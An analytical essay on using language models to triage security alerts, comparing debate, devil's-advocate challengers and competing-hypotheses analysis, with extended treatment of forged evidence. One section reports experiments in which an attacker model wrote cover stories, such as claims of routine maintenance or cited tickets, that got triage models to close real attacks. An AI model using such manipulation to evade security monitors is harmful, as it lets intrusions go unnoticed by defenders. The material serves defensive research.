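Debate slightly reduced both kinds of error. Breaking the job into subtasks raised recall roughly ten times as much as debate did on the first dataset, and more than ten times as much on the others.

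### Challengers that reject real findings

Experiments on finding software weaknesses come closer to the devil's advocate, because a second model tries to disprove the first model's findings. In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) registered the analysis plan in advance and removed the checking stage from an agent that attacks test systems. Median precision fell from 47% to 35%, and recall did not change significantly. In a further experiment, fixed acceptance rules alone removed no false findings, so the benefit came from the checking model.

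The checker kept 93.8% of the genuine findings, but it failed the safety test Moutesidis had set in advance. The minimum was 90%, and the margin of error extended down to 87.5%. If a checker for alerts discarded one in sixteen correct escalations, it would cancel part of any gain in recall.

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes an example of this danger, in which several agents were told to refute each reported weakness. They unanimously rejected a real memory error in a widely used colour-management library, and the finding survived only because the person running the campaign overruled them. In three other cases the agents unanimously accepted a false finding. The system had several mechanisms for rejecting false findings, but only that person could rescue true ones. AIDA's Judge also reversed decisions only to close alerts. It made no mistakes in 31 reversals, but a team that installs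 such a judge should have someone reread a sample of the escalations it overturns.

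## When the attacker supplies the innocent explanation

Suppose the investigator runs one more search on the database alert and finds a change ticket, the form staff use to get permission to alter a system. The ticket approves copying the database to an outside address on that date. An analyst in a hurry would close the alert, but an intruder who knew the company's procedures might have written the ticket to get the alert closed.

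More careful searching doesn't solve this, because the ticket is the kind of record a model should look for when prompted to consider alternative explanations. The ticket could also meet AIDA's strict standard for closing, which accepts positive evidence of a harmless cause.

### How much a ticket is worth

The ticket's value as evidence depends on how often each explanation would produce one. Suppose 30% of backups like this one and 60% of administrators' one-off copies have a ticket. An administrator can ask for permission and still not record the work afterwards. How often a thief would leave a ticket depends mostly on whether thieves can write to the ticket system. The table combines the ticket with the four findings already in the matrix.

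| | Backup | Theft | Administrator's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ticket | 8.1% | 20.4% | 71.5% |
| 1% of thieves would leave a ticket | 5.3% | 0.45% | 94.2% |
| 50% would | 4.4% | 18.4% | 77.2% |
| 95% would | 3.7% | 30.0% | 66.3% |

The ticket is identical in the last three rows. If thieves could hardly ever forge one, it lowers the probability of theft from 20% to about 0.5%. If half of them would, the probability stays near 18% and the ticket is almost useless as evidence. If nearly all of them would, finding a ticket raises the probability above 20%. It therefore matters who could have written the ticket, and reading it more closely may not reveal that.

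Even the nearly unforgeable ticket doesn't justify closing this alert. A $30 check is worth making against a $30,000 theft when the probability of attack is above 0.1%, and here it is still 0.45%. The investigator could close the alert only if fewer than about one thief in 450 would leave a ticket.

An inconsistency score depends on the same judgement but makes it easy to overlook. Before the ticket, theft and the administrator's copy each scored 1. If the model marks the ticket "very inconsistent" with theft, on the grounds that thieves don't apply for permission, theft's score rises to 3 and the harmless copy is clearly favoured. The two stay tied if the model allows for forgery and marks the ticket "consistent" with theft.

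### Why the harmless story is easy to believe

Most alerts are harmless, so an attacker who wants one closed only has to confirm what the investigator already expects. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, argued that it is far easier to reinforce a target's beliefs than to change them. He cited Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of military surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where somebody tried it, and 79% of the cases exploited what the target already believed. The success rate is probably too high to apply elsewhere, because historians are more likely to write about deceptions that worked. Whaley also found that the victims had received some warning in every case, so missing evidence can't fully explain why the deceptions worked.

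A belief can also survive the loss of the evidence for it. Heuer describes experiments in which people kept a false impression of their own abilities even after the experimenters told them that the feedback behind it was invented. In the Second World War, British intelligence tried to make the Germans distrust one double agent so that they would trust other double agents more, but the Germans kept believing in him however blatantly he behaved. This evidence is about people, but if models behave the same way, then when a model investigator discovers that a ticket is forged, it may be safer to start a fresh call without the ticket than to tell the model to ignore it in the same call.

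Heuer thought that alertness to deception often fails on its own and can backfire. An analyst who becomes suspicious of all the evidence has to rely more on preconceptions, and will probably dismiss whatever doesn't fit them. In the database alert, a model warned only that "some records may be false" could dismiss the new destination as a logging error and still accept the ticket.

### Deception as a hypothesis of its own

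Heuer proposed instead that analysts put deception on the list of hypotheses and test it like the others. He says it should stay there until something disproves it, or at least until a systematic search has found no evidence for it.

For the database alert, this means splitting theft into two columns, one for a thief who leaves no cover story and one for a thief who plants a ticket. If half of thieves would plant one, each column starts with a prior of 0.5%. The total probability of theft after the ticket is still 18.4%, but all of it is now in the column for theft with a planted ticket. An investigator without that column could easily conclude that the ticket had ruled out theft.

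The book's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, recommends assessing the other side's motives, opportunities and means for deception, which may require knowing the weaknesses of one's own collection systems. Heuer also suggests adding a scale to the matrix for how easily someone could conceal or fake each item of evidence. A security team could prepare most of that scale in advance. The entries below are for an invented company where an intruder controls the database server and one employee's account.

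| Record | Could this intruder write or change it? |
|---|---|
| Scheduled job on the database server | Yes |
| Change ticket | Yes, if any employee can open one |
| Approval of the ticket by a second person | Only with a second account |
| Login record on a central server | No, but the intruder's own behaviour affects what it contains |
| Firewall record of the destination | No, with the same qualification |
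| Administrator's answer to a phone call | No, unless the administrator is involved |

The investigator can then look up the source of each supporting record before rating the record. Porter's *Toward practical cyber counter deception* recommends a related check for deception campaigns by states: asking how large and well organised an attacker would have to be to carry them out. An attacker can plant the ticket with one stolen account, but would need much more to also plant its approval and a false answer on the phone.

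### A version of the method built for deception

Frank Stech and Christopher Elsässer of MITRE, who devised the krypton example, went further than Heuer in *Midway Revisited* (2004). They warned that ordinary analysis of competing hypotheses could make analysts easier to deceive, because a deceiver can produce a familiar sign of some activity. A country with no enrichment programme might release krypton to frighten its neighbours.

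Their modified procedure adds explicit deception hypotheses and requires two probabilities in each cell, for how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Their software ranks possible observations by the ratio of the two. The ranking shows what a deceiver must hide, can ignore, or might fake. In the database alert, a thief would want to hide the new destination, could ignore the archive tool, and would gain most from faking a job record or a ticket. A defender can use the same ranking to decide which records to protect and check.

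Stech and Elsässer also distinguish local deception, which comes from a single bad source, from "global" deception, which is coordinated. A faulty sensor or a dishonest informant produces errors that seldom match errors elsewhere, whereas a coordinated deception produces the same false picture in several places. The difference matters when an investigator counts confirmations. Suppose a genuine copy with a ticket always has a calendar entry and a chat message too, and a thief has a one-in-ten chance of being able to plant any one of the three. An investigator that treats the forgeries as independent puts the chance of all three at 1 in 1,000 and the probability of theft at 0.05%, and closes the alert. But if one stolen account can write to all three systems, the chance of planting all three is still one in ten, and the probability of theft is 4.3%, which is 43 times the limit for closing.

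Small oddities are useful here because a forger may not think of them all. In *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006) object to Heuer's advice to delete evidence that barely separates the hypotheses. An adversary will fake or hide the strong indicators, so the weak ones may be the only signs of deception left. Suppose the ticket has three odd features, such as having no comments, and each appears in half of genuine tickets and nearly all forged ones. Each counts as "consistent" with both explanations, so Heuer's fourth step would remove all three. If the features are independent, together they would raise the probability of theft from 18% to about 64%.

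Pope and colleagues also reject the rule that the hypothesis with the least evidence against it is probably right. They consider the rule suitable for science, where no adversary forges the data, but insufficient when the evidence may come from untrustworthy sources. In the database alert, for example, a forger can add evidence against theft at will.

Stech and Elsässer illustrated this by reanalyzing the Battle of Midway from the Japanese side. In June 1942 the Japanese navy expected to surprise the American fleet. The Americans had worked out most of the plan by breaking codes and used false radio traffic to suggest that their carriers were still far away in the southwest Pacific. They ambushed the Japanese force and sank four carriers.

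| Hypothesis about the American fleet | Items against it, ordinary method | Items against it, modified method |
|---|---|---|
| Surprised, and sails to retake Midway | 9 | 9 |
| Surprised, and does not respond | 6 | 8 |
| Not surprised, and waits in ambush | 7 | 7 |

By Heuer's rule, the ordinary matrix would have favoured the hypothesis that the American fleet was staying away. The modified one would have favoured an ambush, but by only one item of evidence. The result became decisive only when Stech and Elsässer put the evidence into a Bayesian network, where the probability of an ambush rose from 9% to 98%. They chose the input probabilities 62 years after the battle, so the example shows how the calculation works but is almost no evidence that it would have worked in 1942.

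Japanese planners had discussed the possibility of an ambush in their exercises, but they considered the hypotheses one at a time and dismissed that one. Listing deception as a hypothesis is therefore not enough. The investigator also has to compare it with the other hypotheses on the same evidence.

Stech and Elsässer suggest that the planners could also have tested the radio traffic. A realistic feint towards Australia or New Guinea might have revealed that the American carriers were no longer in the area. The equivalent test for the database alert is an action the intruder hasn't prepared for, such as asking the ticket's owner to confirm it with a physical security key.

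### Can a deception hypothesis explain away anything?

A serious objection to this approach is that almost any evidence can fit a deception hypothesis. An investigator can treat a ticket as forged, and a missing ticket as a sign that the thief didn't bother to forge one. Heuer himself wrote that once an analyst assumes deception, the hypothesis is almost immune to disproof, and he blamed this for the CIA's long trouble over Nosenko. People also find deception satisfying as an explanation, because it replaces accidents and confusion with a plan.

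Whaley found ten cases in which detailed military plans reached the enemy before an attack, and the enemy misjudged the plans in nine of them. Five sets of plans were fakes, and the enemy believed all of them. The other five were genuine, and the enemy rejected four as fakes. In 1977, Israeli military intelligence similarly judged that President Sadat's genuine offer to visit Jerusalem was probably a cover for an Egyptian attack.

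Heuer's reply was to test several hypotheses together, some that assume deception and some that do not. Assigning probabilities strengthens this reply, because the prior for the deception hypothesis must then come out of the prior for theft. Even if every thief planted a ticket, the probability of theft in the database alert could not rise above 31%, so an investigator that concludes "probably theft" from the ticket alone has made an error.

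Because of the same limit, a team can take forgery seriously and still close alerts. If the destination is familiar and a scheduled job is on record, the probability of theft is about 1 in 13,000, assuming that a thief's transfer would have a matching job record one time in ten. If every thief forged the job record, the probability would rise to about 1 in 1,300. That is still low enough to close the alert, because backups are common and thieves seldom send data to an address the server already uses.

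The deception hypothesis can also be tested, if it makes a specific claim. "Somebody may have forged something" is too vague to test, but "an intruder opened this ticket from the stolen account" predicts a login to the ticket system from an unusual device. A log outside the intruder's control can refute that claim by showing no such login. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a capable intruder might have used the employee's own laptop, but it gives the investigator something specific to look for.

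### What cover stories did to models

Canale also used the simulated company to measure directly how cover stories affect models that triage alerts. Even without a cover story, the models that read each alert once lost 31–44% of the detected attacks. They had the relevant records but misjudged them. Canale found that they never cited an event missing from the evidence, and that more than half of the events they cited in real attacks belonged to the attack.

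Canale then added an attacker, another language model that wrote a short text for fields an intruder would control in a real attack, such as the name of the intruder's own program or the reason given for using emergency access. The attacker saw only whether the triage model closed the case, and could then try again.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any cover story | 19 | 4 |
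| Remaining cases, targeted with cover stories | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 6 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within four attempts | 10 (37%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within eight attempts | 15 (56%) | Not tried |

The weaker model closed 34 of the 46 attacks with eight attempts, and the stronger one closed 8 of 28 with four. A better model therefore helped a good deal but did not remove the problem.

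The successful texts described the activity as authorised or routine work, such as maintenance or an automated check, and some cited a ticket number. None of them gave the model a command. Plain commands did much worse. In a separate test, they caused the weaker model to close one case and the stronger model none. The models already had instructions to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. That may stop a command, but a false excuse is still data, and the model has to judge whether it is true. Canale also cites a 2026 study by Rohan Pandey and Archit Bhujang, who found that manipulating the context worked against a model-assisted security team where direct commands failed.

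Repeated attempts would be risky on a real network, because more than 80% of the attacker's attempts led the model to call the case malicious. An intruder would probably alert the analysts before finding a story that worked, but could practise elsewhere. Canale took the stories written against the two Gemini models and showed them to a small model trained for triage. The small model closed 5 of 34 cases without a story, and 11 with the best story for each case. Choosing the best story afterwards overstates the attacker's likely success, but the result suggests that stories developed against one model can work on another.

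These numbers are small and come from one simulation, in which the attacker was a fairly weak model. The triage models also read prepared evidence and could not search to check a story, as a full investigator could.

### What this implies for the three methods

Canale did not test analysis of competing hypotheses, a devil's advocate or debate, so we can only infer their effect on cover stories from how these methods work.

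A matrix should help if it includes a column for theft with a planted explanation and the model considers how easily an attacker could have tampered with the ticket's source when rating the ticket. Otherwise, a believable forged ticket will count as evidence against theft.

A devil's advocate seems better suited to the problem, since it can ask who wrote the ticket and request the login record that would show it. In the tests of AIDA, the challenge only ever led the judge to close alerts. Those closures were all correct, but a planted ticket would give such a challenger a record to cite against a correct escalation. A team could reduce this risk by requiring any objection to an escalation to rest on a record the intruder could not have written.

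Debate looks weakest when all the debaters read the same ticket. A story that usually convinces one copy of a model will convince a majority even more often, as with the attacks that looked like backups. Debaters with separate sources would have a better chance of catching the attack, because the one that reads the firewall records might never see the ticket.

### Rules that a story cannot change

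Another approach is to limit what the model may decide, however convincing it finds the evidence. Canale's closure rule requires high confidence from the model and a risk score below 0.9 from the detection software. The rule had recovered about a third of the weaker model's lost attacks when there was no cover story. When the attacker supplied one, Canale found that the rule lowered the attacker's success rate from 56% to 30% after eight attempts against the weaker model, and from 17% to 8% after four attempts against Gemini 4.

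The rule's risk-score condition offers more protection than its confidence condition. The detection software calculates the risk score before the model reads the alert, so persuading the model doesn't lower it. The confidence comes from the model, and a convincing story can raise it as well as change the verdict. Training can also make the confidence meaningless. A small model that Canale trained on examples with a fixed confidence of 0.9 gave that figure for every answer, which just met the rule's minimum, so the condition never blocked a closure. As the last stage of the complete system, this model missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. Canale recommends calculating confidence separately from the text the model writes and checking it against alerts with known answers, but did not test this.

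The complete system held up better against the attacker. Canale targeted seven attacks whose outcome depended on Gemini 4, with four rounds of feedback for each, and the system missed none. The model did close the targeted alert twice, but both attacks had set off other alerts that the attacker's text could not reach. Seven cases are too few for much confidence, since an attacker with a one-in-three chance of success in each case would fail all seven times about 6% of the time. Still, alerts from separate systems seem a promising defence, because the intruder has to explain away all of them.

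The calculation with the ticket suggests a further rule, which Canale did not test. Code could keep an alert open unless at least one record supporting the harmless explanation comes from a source that the accounts and machines in the alert could not write to. The ticket alone would not meet this condition, but an approval that a second person confirmed on their own device would.

One test gives some indirect support for relying on such records. Canale's models normally received background on staff roles, working hours and registered devices, which an intruder would usually find hard to change. Without this background, the share of all attacks that reached analysts through the weaker model fell from 30% to 21%, and false alarms did not decrease. The test involved no cover stories, so it shows only that the background helps in ordinary cases.

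Somebody would have to maintain the list of who can write to each source, and an out-of-date entry could let a forgery through. The rule would also fail against an administrator who steals the database under a properly approved ticket. Every record would then be genuine, so the investigator would need evidence of what happened to the data after it left.

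## Costs in computing, delay and analyst attention

A devil's advocate, a judge or a debate adds model calls to each investigation, which cost money and take time. At the prices in recent studies, the extra calls usually cost less than the analysts' time, because a person has to check every alert that the model escalates.

### Tokens, seconds and dollars

Providers charge for every token (a fragment of a word) that a model reads or writes. The table gives averages per alert for systems that Tsegai and colleagues ran on GPT-4.1 and Canale ran on Gemini. The two rows on debate give ratios from tests on general questions.

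| System | Tokens | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, single pass (the direct prompt) | 5,075 | – | $0.016 |
| GPT-4.1, majority vote of three investigations | 28,002 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, Chain-of-Verification | 33,438 | – | $0.107 |
| GPT-4.1, AIDA | 33,942 | 12.7 | $0.109 |
| AIDA's Strategist alone (300 alerts) | 6,737 | – | – |
| Strategist and Adversary (300 alerts) | 14,589 | – | – |
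| Strategist and Judge (300 alerts) | 15,383 | – | – |
| Full AIDA (300 alerts) | 36,988 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, one reading of the alert | – | 0.9 | $0.0008 |
| Gemini 4, one reading of the alert | – | 6.1 | $0.009 |
| Debate, compared with a vote of nine answers | 3.4 times | 1.6 times | – |
| Debate, compared with one answer | 4 to 6 times | – | – |

The Gemini calls were cheap partly because other software had already gathered the evidence. When Canale let Gemini 4 run its own searches, the cost of the test rose from $1.99 to $2.91.

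Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting and found that both produced about the same amount of text, but debate used more tokens because each copy of the model reads the others' answers in every round. The total number of answers read per round rises from six with three debaters to thirty with six. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025) compared debate with a single answer in *iMAD* and found that debate raised accuracy by 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points on six sets of questions.

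The dollar figures will soon be out of date, but the token ratios should last longer because they depend mostly on how often the agents reread the evidence. GPT-4.1 is already old, and a team could run Qwen3.5 9B, the small model that matched it, on its own hardware. That would not always be cheaper, though. Canale priced a reserved graphics processor at about $190 for two days, compared with $2 for roughly 160 calls to Gemini 4 over the same period. At those prices, the processor would be cheaper only above about 8,000 alerts a day.

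AIDA's 12.7 seconds matter little compared with the wait for a person. In Canale's simulation, human review of every alert contained 32 attacks, after a median of 28.7 minutes. Automatic action on the model's verdicts cut the median to 8.9 minutes but contained only 17 attacks, and two of its 16 daily actions hit harmless activity. An investigation can therefore take a few more seconds for argument, but lengthening the analysts' queue may add too much delay.

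### 10,000 alerts a day

Suppose a team receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 come from attacks, and the error rates from ALERT-BENCH carry over.

| Per day | Single pass | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts missed | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Attack alerts escalated | 6.0 | 9.7 |
| False alarms | 10 | 117 |
| Share of escalated alerts that are attacks | 38% | 8% |
| Computing cost | $160 | $1,090 |

AIDA catches 3.7 more attack alerts a day and raises about 107 more false alarms, so analysts must make roughly 29 extra checks for each extra attack alert caught. At the $30 a check assumed earlier, those checks cost about $860. Computing adds $250, for a total of about $1,100, far below the $30,000 assumed for a missed theft. But if a check takes ten minutes, the extra false alarms take up 18 hours a day, more than two analysts' shifts.

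The result depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

| Attack alerts among 10,000 | Extra human checks per extra attack alert caught | Total extra cost per attack alert caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | $110 |
| 10 | 29 | $1,100 |
| 1 | 290 | $11,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,900 | $111,000 |

When a $30,000 theft is at stake, AIDA is worth its cost as long as at least one alert in about 27,000 comes from an attack. The benchmark barely shows this cost because attacks are so common in it. AIDA caught 84 more attack alerts there than the single pass did, with only 11 more false alarms.

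These figures depend on the team's alerts resembling those in the benchmark, where most attack alerts came from scans. They also count each attack alert as a separate theft, which exaggerates the benefit when one attack sets off many alerts. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain. The single pass raised one false alarm in 1,022 harmless alerts, which is compatible with 2 to 55 false alarms a day in the larger queue, and the range for AIDA is about 67 to 204.

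The calculation also assumes that analysts recognise every attack they are sent. With AIDA, about twelve false alarms would reach them for each real attack, and they might start to skim. AIDA's lead would disappear if the longer queue made them miss about four in ten of the attacks they would otherwise recognise.

The figures above compare two complete systems. The costs and savings of the challenge and judgment steps, which reduced false alarms but not misses, can also be calculated separately. At the rates in the main test, these steps save about 300 checks a day, worth $9,100, and their extra tokens cost about $970. In the smaller ablation, the saving was equivalent to 160 checks a day, still worth five times the cost of the computing. The Adversary alone would need to prevent only 23 false alarms a day to pay for its tokens, but the ablation was too small to establish whether it does.

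### Hedged verdicts

A challenge can also make a model less likely to reach a verdict. AIDA's Judge must close or escalate each alert by the third round, so the counts above reflect this effect. When an investigator can also answer "uncertain", the effect can go uncounted. If a devil's advocate led it to give that answer for 3% of harmless alerts, analysts would have 300 more alerts a day to read, but a test that doesn't count uncertain answers as false alarms would miss them all. A team comparing methods should therefore count every uncertain answer as an escalation.

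A vague escalation also takes longer to check. A conclusion such as "Probably an unrecorded copy, although theft cannot be excluded" could apply to thousands of alerts. It would be more useful to name the record that would settle the question and explain why the investigator could not get it.

### What analysts do with a verdict

A human check helps little if the analyst just agrees with the model. Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested this in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* with 167 professional security analysts and a Microsoft product that triages reported emails.

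The trial randomly assigned the analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. The control group had no AI and saw the emails in random order. The "aware" group saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it labelled malicious first. The "blind" group saw the emails in the same order but didn't know an AI was involved. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and analysts earned four points for each malicious email they correctly identified and one for each harmless email.

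The agent had judged all 93 emails in the pool correctly, so Bono had to make up mistakes for it. Each queue included one malicious email with a "not malicious" verdict and an explanation that suited a similar harmless email. It also included one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong in the control group | Wrong in the aware group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Not malicious | 17% | 46% |
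| Harmless | Not malicious | 35% | 14% |
| Malicious | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 48% | 54% |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. The analysts did not simply accept the agent's alarms, and they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. But a "not malicious" verdict influenced them strongly, which helped when the email was harmless and did a lot of harm when it was an attack.

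*ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that analysts who saw an AI verdict of "safe" missed three times as many attacks as those without a hint. This claim, which now circulates without its context, apparently comes from Bono, whose figures of 46% and 17% give a ratio of 2.7. However, those figures apply only to attacks that the agent had wrongly called harmless, and each analyst saw just one of those. Across all the malicious emails in the queue, both groups caught about four in five.

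Bono instead concludes that people should not review the emails an agent considers harmless, because they will mostly agree with it. The product already closes those emails automatically. If the agent recognises 80% of malicious emails, automatic closure leaves 70% caught overall, compared with 79% in the control group. After an adjustment for experience, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. But the aware analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had called harmless. If they had reviewed those emails as well, total recall would have been about 81%. Reviewing closures therefore adds protection, and the real objection is the time it takes. Bono created the agent's errors by changing its verdicts on emails it had originally recognised, so its genuine mistakes may be harder to spot.

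Analysts who read only the emails the agent had flagged found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, or 3.1 times as many under less favourable assumptions. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from having fewer harmless emails to read, which doesn't require showing analysts the agent's verdict. A team could therefore hide the verdict until the analyst has reached their own, and keep most of the gain in speed. The blind group worked roughly this way, but Bono does not report how it did on the emails the agent got wrong.

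In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts who used Dropzone AI's product in simulated investigations were also 45–61% faster, and they were 22–29% more accurate. Average gains like these are possible even if analysts rely heavily on the AI when it wrongly reassures them, because most of an AI's verdicts are right.

Neither study showed analysts a devil's advocate's objection next to the verdict, and Tsegai and colleagues have not tested how analysts use AIDA's record of its arguments. An objection might weaken the effect of a wrong "not malicious" verdict, or strengthen it if the analyst assumes the system has already dealt with every doubt. Antipov recommends giving analysts the sequence of events, the original records and a list of what the investigator could not find out, instead of a label.

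### Challenging only some verdicts

Challenging only the proposed closures, as a team worried about missed attacks might do, would still have required 79% of the challenges on ALERT-BENCH and would have produced none of the Judge's 31 corrections. AIDA's Strategist proposed closing 986 of the 1,247 alerts, and all the corrections were to proposed escalations.

Challenging only escalations would have kept all 31 corrections. In the queue of 10,000, it would require about 430 challenges a day and cost roughly $40 instead of $970. This is a cheap way to reduce false alarms, but it can't recover a missed attack, and a record planted by an intruder could help the challenger close an escalation about a real attack.

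The case for challenging closures depends on whether someone can build a better challenger. The single pass misses about one attack in every 2,500 alerts it closes, so having people recheck closures would cost $75,000 per missed attack found. A model's challenge costs about ten cents. If it recovered only one in ten of the missed attacks, computing would cost $2,400 per recovered attack. If it also wrongly reopened 1% of the closures, the additional checks would bring the total to about $10,000, still less than the assumed loss from theft. However, AIDA's challenger recovered none of its seven missed attacks, so these estimates justify an experiment but not yet buying the product.

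Another option is to challenge only uncertain verdicts, which works fairly well on ordinary questions. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), one model answers first, and the system checks the probabilities that model assigned to the words of its answer. If these suggest uncertainty, a second model challenges the answer, and the system adds more help only if the uncertainty remains. The system used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single model and matched or beat full debate. The paper's proof that this method improves accuracy assumes that other models often have the right answer when the first is uncertain.

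Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, asked models whether one statement in a student's essay supported another, attacked it or was unrelated. Debating all 2,407 pairs of statements gave an F1 score of 0.561, almost the same as no debate (0.562). Debating only the 14% of pairs where the model's confidence was below 0.70 gave 0.585. Baba and Chudziak chose this cut-off using the same pairs, so the true benefit may be smaller. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 sent 48% of pairs to debate and lowered the score to 0.571.

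Challenging only doubtful verdicts misses cases where a model is confident and wrong. Canale measured stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite also scored 0.25, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. Flash-lite wrongly closed 31 attack alerts, at least 17 of them with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more, and those 17 would have gone unchallenged. So would the mailbox alert in which AIDA's Strategist reported an attack with 95% confidence when none had happened.

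Fan and colleagues also found confidence scores unreliable. In their system, a model argues against its own answer, and a small classifier then checks the text for signs of hesitation to decide whether a debate is worthwhile. This cut token use by up to 92%. But they designed the classifier to skip debate on confidently wrong answers as well as right ones, because debate seldom corrects the wrong ones. This saves money on quiz questions, but in a security team it would leave a well-disguised attack unchallenged if the model confidently judged it harmless.

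Signals that don't depend on the model's self-assessment seem safer. One is an empty search, which preceded four of AIDA's seven missed attacks. However, AIDA averaged 1.17 empty searches per alert, so selecting alerts this way would probably include many harmless ones. Another signal is the detection software's risk score. When Canale sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, the system made 19% fewer model calls and reached the same decisions.

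A team can also reserve the expensive method for its most valuable systems. If a missed attack costs $3 million instead of $30,000, AIDA pays for itself even when only one alert in 2.7 million comes from an attack. If a missed attack costs $1,000, at least one alert in 900 must come from an attack. To choose which systems to cover, the team needs an accurate list of what each machine does, which Antipov points out many companies lack. An intruder may also start on an unimportant machine. In one of the scenarios Canale simulated, a compromised laptop gives the attacker access to production systems, so the team should value the laptop by the systems an attacker could reach from it.
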